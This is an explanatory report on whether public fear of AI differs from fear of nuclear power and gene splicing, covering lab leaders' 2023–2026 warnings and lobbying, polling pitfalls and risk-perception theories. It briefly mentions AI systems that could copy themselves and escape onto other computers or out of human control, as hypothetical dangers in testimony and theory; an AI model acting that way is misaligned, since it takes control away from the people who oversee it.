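# Public fear of AI compared with earlier technologies, and how people respond when AI companies ask for regulation

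## What the AI companies have asked for, and how opinion is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, recognising faces or planning a task. It became widely discussed after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, in November 2022. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys of public opinion in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and concluded that Americans and Britons may be more concerned than optimistic about AI's effects, although the balance varies between surveys and many people report both feelings.

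Nuclear power, gene splicing, genetically modified food and the internet all frightened people, to very different degrees. One visible difference with AI is that the heads of the companies building it have said publicly that it could end in catastrophe, and have asked governments to regulate it. Is fear of AI unusual in size or kind compared with fear of those earlier technologies, and do the companies' warnings add to it? The second question depends on what the companies said, and both depend on surveys, which are easy to misread.

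### Warnings, rules and slowdowns

Lab leaders are the heads of companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They have made three kinds of public statement that people often confuse. They have warned that AI is dangerous, asked governments for rules and, much less often, asked all developers to slow down. A leader can make one kind of statement without making the others. Here, an "industry call for regulation" means a request for rules or for a slowdown, so a warning alone does not count.

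The request for a slowdown came first, and mostly from outside the leading companies. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the signatories wanted a six-month halt to training any model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names a week later, including Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generator company Stability AI. By September the total had passed 30,000.

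Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known request for rules on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the US Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he also issued a warning and turned down a pause at the same hearing.

Altman gave the warning only when pressed. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was testifying beside him, remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction.

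On rules he was much more specific. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement, proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do as king for a day, he gave three answers:

- a new agency that licenses the most capable systems and can take the licence away;
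- safety tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- audits by independent experts.

He wanted lighter treatment for small companies and for open-source projects, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use.

Senator Josh Hawley then asked about the six-month pause. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He argued that safety standards should determine when a company may train a model, and he did not want a "calendar-clock pause". He rejected the pause even though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a pause of that length would have had little effect on that project.

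Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the companies at the hearing asked for different things. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI, overseen by existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she said she did not think so.

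Six days later, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders published a post on "superintelligence", their word for future systems far more capable than any human-level AI. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) explicitly warns of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from people. It also asks for an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The three founders also suggested an agreed yearly limit on how fast the most advanced systems could improve, which is about as close as OpenAI came that spring to proposing a slowdown. They thought stopping altogether would be risky and close to unworkable, since it would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

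The most quoted warning followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". Three lab leaders signed the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two co-founders of xAI are on the list of notable signatories, but Musk is not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Bill Gates. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from the leadership of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

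The sentence mentions no law, agency or pause. The organisers deliberately kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. It is only a warning, although people often cite it as a request for regulation from the companies.

A company can also ask for regulation in general while fighting a particular law. In June 2023, TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The report drew on European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo noted that Altman had spent the previous month touring world capitals and speaking of the need for global rules.

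The clearest test came a year later in California, where a state bill, SB 1047, would have put safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor on 21 August 2024 under the heading "OPPOSE", and in the same letter restated its support for federal regulation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) summarised the argument that the bill would slow the industry and could damage American competitiveness. Google and Meta also opposed it. Fortune (2024) described a letter to the governor in which Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but still worried about overly broad enforcement. Fortune (2024) also quoted Musk as saying that California "should probably pass" the bill. The governor vetoed it that September. OpenAI's position is at least consistent on paper,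 since a company can support a national rule and oppose separate state rules, but anyone who had heard only the 2023 testimony would have expected OpenAI to support the bill.

The companies moved further apart after that. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier. Amodei, by contrast, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and for a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models. Anthropic endorsed a narrower California bill, SB 53, that September. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of catastrophe and asked for transparency laws. Requests for a slowdown stayed rare among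 lab leaders until an appeal in September 2026.

### Reading a poll

Pollsters question about a thousand people and infer from their answers what millions would say. Dreksler and colleagues trace the difficulties of doing this to the choices of whom to ask and what to ask.

Take the people first. Even a perfectly random sample differs from the whole population by luck. The usual margin of error is a range wide enough to catch the true figure in about 19 samples out of 20, and the formula for it is roughly

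1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. If half of 1,000 people say yes, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. Quadrupling the sample only halves it. A comparison of two separate polls contains the luck of both, so a change between two polls of 1,000 has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance stops being a comfortable explanation. And the formula covers luck alone. If a pollster reaches only the sort of person who enjoys online surveys, a larger sample just gives the wrong answer more precisely.

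The wording of a poll question can change the result by more than the margin of error. The press release for the extinction statement cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but it did not give the question or the sample. People who agree with that may be thinking of killer machines, mass unemployment or faked news. If the pollster had asked the same people to estimate the chance of human extinction this century, the result might well have been much less alarming. The term "AI" also covered chess programs and spam filters long before it covered chatbots, so two people answering the same question may be judging different things. Polls about nuclear power from the 1970s and polls about AI from the 2020s almost never share a question, so differences between their results reflect phrasing as well as fear.

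A pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" prompts people to think about AI, and they can easily answer "very." Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them. Pollsters usually measure it by asking an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, and counting how many people mention AI. The two measures can differ widely, since a person may be sincerely worried about AI when asked but otherwise go months without thinking about it. Lawmakers have reason to care about the difference because people seldom vote based on a worry that they don't think about unprompted.

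None of this establishes cause. Suppose a survey finds that people who have heard about the lab leaders' warnings are more worried than people who have not. The warnings may have worried them, or people who were already worried may follow AI news and so have come across the warnings. Heavy news readers may also hear more warnings and worry more about everything. A survey taken only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

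Comparing answers to the same question before and after an event gives limited evidence of the event's effect, because other things happen in between. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the pause letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and cites polls showing widespread concern. But the same page lists other events from those six months, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the EU's law. The extinction statement also came out in that period. If worry rose over those months, the polls cannot show how much of the rise was due to the letter. A more basic problem is the lack of good tracking studies, which ask comparable samples an identical question year after year. Dreksler and colleagues found this lack even though they drew on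 a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies.

### What random assignment adds

Researchers can avoid the problem with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people different texts to read and then ask everyone the same question.

In an invented example, a researcher recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns 1,000 of them to read a neutral paragraph about what AI is. The other 1,000 read the same paragraph plus a sentence reporting that the head of an AI company has warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Everyone then says how worried they are. In the neutral group, 500 people (50 percent) say they are worried, compared with 560 (56 percent) in the warned group.

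The coin flip makes the comparison fair because it puts roughly equal numbers of pessimists, engineers and heavy news readers in each group, and also balances traits the researcher never thought to measure. Apart from chance, only the added sentence can explain the gap. The estimated effect of the warning is 6 points, with a margin of about 4.4, so the true effect is plausibly between about 1.6 and 10.4 points. A common mistake is to report such a result as "56 percent worried after warning" without mentioning that 50 percent were worried in the group that didn't see the warning.

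The example leaves part of the second question open because it cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the person giving it. To do that, the researcher needs a third group, who read the same warning attributed to a university scientist. If 55 percent of them are worried, the company head appears to add 1 point over the scientist. That difference is far inside the margin of error, so 1,000 people per group would be too few to tell whether the speaker matters. Detecting the effect of who gives a warning tends to require much larger samples than detecting the effect of the warning itself.

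Experiments also have weaknesses. Participants are paid to read a paragraph and answer questions a minute or two later, without hearing a rival expert dispute it, and the effect may be gone within days. By 2026, even the neutral group has lived through three years of headlines about lab leaders and extinction, so a study run now measures the effect of one more warning on people who have probably heard several.

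## Theories of why some technologies frighten people more than others

The number of people a technology kills is a poor guide to how much the public fears it. Car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe than driving. Psychologists began measuring this mismatch in the 1970s. Other researchers have traced fear to news coverage, political values or distrust of whoever runs the technology. Some now argue that AI frightens people partly for a reason that didn't apply to older technologies.

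### Dread risk and unknown risk

Researchers began measuring how people perceive risk in response to work by Chauncey Starr, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. In 1969, Starr tried to infer from historical data which risks society accepts. He concluded that people tolerate roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives, if the benefit is the same. His method assumed that society had already found about the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error.

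In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. Four scales concern how familiar the risk is: how new it is, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, and how well scientists do. The other five cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can prevent the harm, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it on a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

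Thirty hazards with nine ratings each make a large table, but many of the columns nearly repeat one another. Hazards that people rate as voluntary, for instance, usually also come out as controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a method for finding how few underlying scores could produce such a pattern. A teacher with marks for algebra, geometry, French and Spanish might notice that the marks for algebra and geometry rise and fall together, as do the marks for the two languages. Two numbers per pupil would then do nearly as well as four. Applied to hazards, the method treats each average rating as roughly

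rating ≈ a × D + b × U + a leftover

where D and U are the hazard's scores on two underlying factors, and the weights a and b differ from scale to scale. A computer finds the scores and weights that come closest to reproducing the table. It does not name the factors. The researchers do that, by looking at which scales carry the heaviest weights.

Fischhoff and colleagues named their two factors dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people who did not choose it. Unknown risk is the degree to which it feels new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. These groupings have changed slightly over the years. In the 1978 data, involuntary exposure fell under unknown risk.

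*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study of the same 30 items, compared experts with laypeople. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it much lower. For the 25 items with usable estimates of annual deaths, the experts' ratings matched the deaths so closely that they seem to have meant little else by "risk". Lay ratings matched the deaths only moderately. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait, and almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. An official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it in a given year at about two million to one.

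The dread score matters most for regulation. Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople considered hazards with higher dread scores riskier, and wanted their risks reduced more and regulated more strictly. Experts' views of risk were much less closely related to the two factors.

The ratings of dread and risk match partly because the same people gave both, and someone who dreads reactors is unlikely to call them safe. Researchers also disagree about whether the "dread" factor measures an emotion at all or mostly a belief that the consequences would be severe. The analysis uses average ratings, so it can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does.

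Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The ranking of the 30 items was nearly the same, and the same two factors explained it. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and lack of choice and lack of control contributed more to it. On a scale where each participant gave the least risky item a 10, handguns averaged highest at 77, nuclear power was second at 64, and motor vehicles averaged 50. Because the list dates from 1978, it includes neither computers nor AI.

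### Placing AI on the two axes

Nuclear power is high on both dread and unknown risk. Cars are low on unknown risk because crashes are immediate, familiar and well understood. They also belong well below nuclear power on dread, since a driver has some control and most crashes kill few people.

AI is harder to place. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) apply the psychometric approach to AI, but they focus mainly on how people weigh its risks against its benefits. Judging from the wording of the nine scales, not from published ratings, AI would probably score high on unknown risk because it is new, its workings are hard to observe, and scientists disagree about where it leads.

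AI's dread score should depend on which AI a person has in mind. A film recommender is harmless and easy to ignore. A system that escapes human control would be catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and imposed on everybody, so it would score at the high end of the dread scale, with nuclear war. The theory therefore predicts that people will feel much more fear, and more strongly demand strict rules, when they think about existential risk than when they think about their phones. The small number of deaths from AI so far should make little difference. Everyday use should make AI feel less unknown, but it wouldn't necessarily make people dread a catastrophe less.

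However, people may not compare hazards trait by trait. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were overall. Participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its profile on the nine scales is very different. Johnson and Tversky suspected that people react to a new risk according to what it reminds them of, and that some of the fear of reactors came from their likeness to nuclear weapons. If they were right, how much people fear AI depends a good deal on what it is compared to. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, and readers who accept the comparison may transfer some of their dread of those hazards to AI.

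### Social amplification

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that the psychometric studies ignored the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to combine the two views. In social amplification, media, experts and institutions make the public response to a hazard larger or smaller than its direct harm alone would produce.

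The process has two stages. In the first, information about a hazard passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call stations: scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies, and friends and co-workers. Each station drops some of the message, stresses other parts and passes on the result. Four features of the information tend to raise alarm: its volume, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and the images it brings to mind. Reassuring coverage may not cancel out frightening coverage, so even balanced reporting can increase fear if there is enough of it.

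In the second stage, people interpret what they have heard and act on it, and their actions have further consequences. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French rivals were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25 percent. A competitor's accident could hurt an AI company in the same way.

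How far an event's consequences spread depends partly on what Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value, meaning what it seems to reveal about future trouble. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody really understands or controls the system. Resignations and scientific disputes can also have high signal value. The public may infer that managers are hiding the risks when officials or executives resign "in conscience", and that experts do not understand the risks when scientists dispute a study.

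The framework predicts more concern about AI than the visible harm would justify, because AI news has all four alarming features. It also predicts that fear will jump after revealing events instead of growing steadily with use. A lab leader's warning might well be such an event, since the person in charge of the hazard is saying that it could get out of hand. But Kasperson and colleagues expected a statement from an independent scientist to carry more weight than a press release from the nuclear industry, and a lab leader is an industry source with an alarming message. Whether people believe such a warning depends more on how they view the speaker than on the technology.

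The framework's main weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome once the outcome is known. Kasperson and colleagues also described the opposite process, attenuation, in which the public pays little attention to serious hazards such as indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt. If AI turned out to frighten nobody, the framework could explain that as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict the public response to a new risk.

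### Political values and trust

Neither approach explains why people who see the same news disagree. According to cultural cognition, a theory that Dan Kahan and colleagues developed from Douglas and Wildavsky's work, people judge dangers in line with their view of how society should be organised. Individualists think people should look after themselves with little government interference, while egalitarians want smaller differences in wealth, power and status. Egalitarians have worried more than individualists about many earlier technologies, so one would expect the same split over AI.

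O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues tested this idea on 3,524 American adults in May 2021 (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). They also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course. Participants answered questions about their values, then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. They gave their views on AI in general and on particular uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

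Individualists were more supportive of AI, as expected, but so were egalitarians and people who generally avoid risk, two groups that are usually suspicious of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. This is a guess, and coverage of biased algorithms could easily have changed that expectation since. The survey was also conducted eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, when respondents had probably heard far less about the risk of extinction from AI. Still, it shows that the usual political split over technology did not automatically extend to AI.

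People's values helped predict whether they supported government regulation. Including the direct influence of values raised the share of variation in that support explained by the researchers' statistical model from 8 to 20 percent. For support for using AI, the share rose only from 46 to 47 percent, because perceived benefit already predicted much of that support.

Perceived benefit, by contrast, had little to do with regulation. Cutting its link to people's views on use and rules lowered the share of variation explained for regulation from 20 to 19 percent. This is awkward for a simple reading of the psychometric work. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that across many technologies, people who see more benefit tend to see less risk. One might therefore expect enthusiasts to want fewer rules. In the 2021 data, people with higher incomes, people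 in cities and people in analytical jobs saw more benefit to themselves and supported AI's use more, and they were also more likely to want it regulated. Older and more conservative respondents were warier of AI's use and less keen on regulation. So a poll showing wide support for AI rules is not, by itself, evidence of wide fear. (The model assumes that values shape perceived benefit, which shapes support. The same data could fit a different order.)

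Trust in institutions may also affect how much a technology frightens people. Kasperson and colleagues observed that the wider damage from an accident often depends less on injuries and deaths than on whether people think the responsible institutions are competent and fair, and whom they can blame. On this view, people should fear AI most where they trust neither the companies building it nor the government overseeing them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found much stronger public support for "careful management" of AI than for government regulation. Many people may want somebody in charge of AI but doubt that the state can do it well, or they may simply dislike government in general. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it didn't test trust as a cause.

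### Whether being humanlike is a separate cause of fear

None of the nine scales measures whether a technology might do a job that seems to need a human mind, a possibility that hardly arises for a nuclear reactor or a genetically modified tomato. Dong, Conway and colleagues argue in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* that this possibility may be a source of fear unique to AI. In their model, people have a rough idea of the traits a job requires and the traits AI could have, and the mismatch between the two causes fear.

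The researchers surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, with samples representative by age and gender. The six occupations in the survey were doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person should be to do each job well. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have the same eight traits. Finally, they rated how much they feared AI in each job, again from 0 to 100.

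For each participant and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's rating at least met the requirement. If a participant thinks a judge needs a fairness of 90 and a warmth of 40, and that AI could reach 80 and 50, only warmth counts as a match. The count runs from 0 to 8 and ignores the size of the gap, so falling one point short is the same as falling 60 short.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, above 64 in each, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, below 53. These differences were far larger than chance would produce, and national wealth, religiosity and a country's standing in AI did not explain them. AI judges were among the two most feared uses of AI in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17.

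Dong and colleagues' main prediction, which they registered before collecting the data, was that people would report less fear when more traits matched. The results supported this, but the effect was tiny. Each extra match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the number of matches explained 0.4 percent of the variation in individual answers. The study could detect such a small effect because it had 10,000 participants, but the effect is almost useless for predicting how any one of them feels.

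The fit looks much better when the answers are averaged for each job in each country. The count then explained 40 percent of the variation in fear. Averaging removes the quirks of individuals, which is also why the 1978 hazard ratings look so orderly. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. The figure also falls to 15 percent after allowing for some jobs raising more fear than others everywhere. The relationship did not run in the expected direction in China, Japan or Turkey, and the model substantially underestimated fear of AI judges, the use that people feared most consistently.

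Taken alone, people's ratings of AI's potential did not predict fear, either for individuals or for countries, while their ratings of what the job requires explained 28.5 percent of the variation in average fear between countries. A good part of the result may therefore just be that people are more afraid of handing over jobs they consider demanding. But the match between the two ratings still predicted fear after Dong and colleagues controlled for both, so it does seem to add something beyond the separate ratings.

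The older theories may have missed a cause of fear, but the study cannot show this. Dong and colleagues did not collect ratings of dread or unknown risk, ask about a second technology for comparison, or control for worries about jobs and privacy. The order of the occupations also fits the older theory fairly well. A defendant doesn't choose the judge, can do little about the verdict and may lose years of life to it, whereas a reader who dislikes an AI journalist can read something else. A better test would have the same people rate each use of AI on both the nine scales and the eight traits, then check whether the mismatch still predicts fear after controlling for dread.

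Even if it passed that test, the mismatch model would cover only part of what people fear from AI. It describes the fear that a machine will fall short of the person it replaces, and it implies that people should worry less as they come to see AI as fairer, warmer and more competent. But the lab leaders warn about systems that become too capable to control, and greater capability is a reason to worry more about that danger.

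## How the public and regulators met earlier technologies

Theories of fear are easier to judge against technologies with longer histories. Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, genetically modified food, nanotechnology, computers and computer networks were all once new and hard for laypeople to observe. The public response ranged from near indifference to lasting opposition. Governments regulated some of them before they went on sale and others decades later. Some developers warned about their own work, and others only asked for rules.

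### Nuclear power

Americans liked the idea of nuclear power at first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the few early polls as highly favourable and the press coverage as overwhelmingly positive. Much of the early worry came from weapons. In the late 1950s, fallout from bomb tests became front-page news, scientists disagreed openly about the harm from low doses of radiation, and people grew uneasy about radiation from any source, including power stations.

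In October 1978, when the pollster Harris asked about nuclear power in general, supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Five months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania malfunctioned and leaked a little radiation, killing nobody. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls taken by January 1980. In the Harris polls, support for building more plants exceeded opposition by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979 and was 12 points in January 1980. Belief in the plants' safety hardly changed. A week after the accident, 67 percent of people called them very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 percent the previous October.

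People felt differently about a nuclear plant nearby. Gallup found 45 percent of Americans against one in their area in 1976, 60 percent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and 73 percent in June 1986, two months after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Gallup links the rise to the two accidents, but much of the turn against local plants seems to have come before Three Mile Island. Gallup's first two readings are almost three years apart, and Harris had already found Americans 56 to 35 percent against a local plant in October 1978. A CBS News and New York Times poll shortly after the accident gave virtually the same result as Harris.

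Chernobyl's effect on public opinion is also disputed. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 62 percent of Americans opposed building more plants after the explosion, the first time a majority had done so. The sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, citing Rosa's own analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, during the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If that is right, fear of nuclear weapons turned people against reactors a second time.

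Support for nuclear power has since recovered. The share of Americans who favour nuclear energy fell to 44 percent in 2016 but reached 61 percent in March 2025, one point below the record high, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59 percent want more nuclear plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. In March 2026, 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest of five readings since 2013, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Even then, 53 percent opposed a plant in their own area.

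It isn't clear that people have become less afraid of nuclear power. When Pew Research Center asked supporters for their main reason, 40 percent said that it is clean or low in carbon, and only 13 percent said that it is safe. Safety was still the most common reason opponents gave. Many people may have decided that their need for electricity outweighs their fear.

The United States had binding rules for nuclear power before it had a nuclear power industry. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946. When it opened the field to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission to write safety regulations and to license each reactor twice, once before construction and again before operation. But Congress also told the Commission to promote the industry, and Walker and Wellock consider the two jobs incompatible. In 1956 the Commission let a group of utilities start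 building an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, even though its own safety advisers had reported that they knew too little to be sure the plant would not endanger the public. The way officials ran the licensing system gradually damaged public confidence.

Nuclear companies asked for a law to give them more accident cover, rather than one to restrain them. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which seemed too little for a serious accident. In 1957, a General Electric manager told Congress that the firm would stop work on a plant under construction unless the government provided more. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that August, added $500 million of government cover.

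The gravest warnings were about weapons and came from the physicists who had built the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the first proposals for international control to Niels Bohr in July 1944, a year before the first test. After the war, veterans of the bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists to press for such control. *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023) describes how the Federation turned to advertisers in 1946 to help persuade the public. Only 17 percent of Americans polled in October 1945 had wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs.

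Starting late that summer, radio hosts read the scientists' messages on air. One announcer compared ignorance about the atom to sitting on a keg of dynamite. The messages mostly asked people to keep informed and form discussion groups. Melillo says the campaign failed because it gave people nothing useful to do, the scientists quarreled, and money was short. That is plausible, but US-Soviet talks were breaking down at the same time, and better advertising probably would not have saved them. The scientists had more success at home, where the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* credits the group with helping to pass the law that kept the bomb under civilian control.

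### Recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for developers urging restraint is recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to do it in 1973. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had made the first such hybrid, soon got calls from researchers who wanted materials for what he called "horror experiments". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that when Berg asked about the dangers, he found the researchers had not considered them at all.

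In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, some of them cancer-causing, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, so the altered DNA might spread. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,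 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume work if the precautions matched the danger of each experiment. The NIH issued its guidelines 16 months later. They set four levels of physical containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and a shower before leaving. For some experiments, they also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

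Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers that had paid little attention "erupted with scare headlines" after scientists thought they had calmed the public. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, residents packed a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about Harvard's proposed laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci had told the press that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The following February, the council let the work go ahead under an ordinance that Time called only slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law is true only of Congress.

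Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. The Harvard Crimson reported that the House and Senate versions differed over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. A House chairman had asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill.

The scientists who had raised the alarm fought the legislation. Berg told Congress that laws governing research methods would stifle creativity, and wrote to a California legislator that he was "unalterably opposed" to the intent of a state bill. In early 1978 he drafted a new letter noting that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines that year. That left conditions on federal grants as the only national rules, and these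 did not bind private firms.

OpenAI followed a similar course between 2023 and 2024, when it warned of danger, asked for oversight and then opposed a particular bill. Unlike OpenAI, Berg's group stopped its own experiments before asking anything of anyone else, and by 1978 it had four years of reassuring results. But not all its members were free of commercial interests. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the field.

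The order of events suggests that the warning frightened the public. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, described "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake. But Vellucci had long enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard, and activists were leafleting the neighbourhood, so the fight in Cambridge might have happened even without the warning. David Baltimore, another signatory, thought things would have gone much worse if the scientists had kept quiet.

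A national survey a decade later found more ambivalence than panic. Harris interviewed 1,273 adults in late 1986 for the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). Only 19 percent had heard of any danger from genetically engineered products. When asked, 52 percent said a serious danger was at least somewhat likely, but 66 percent expected genetic engineering to make life better. The closing chapter, *The Future of Biotechnology*, reports that 77 percent agreed the potential danger made strict regulations necessary, while 82 percent wanted research to continue. Fifty-five percent agreed that people had greatly exaggerated the risks, so at least 32 percent agreed both that strict regulations were necessary and that the risks had been exaggerated.

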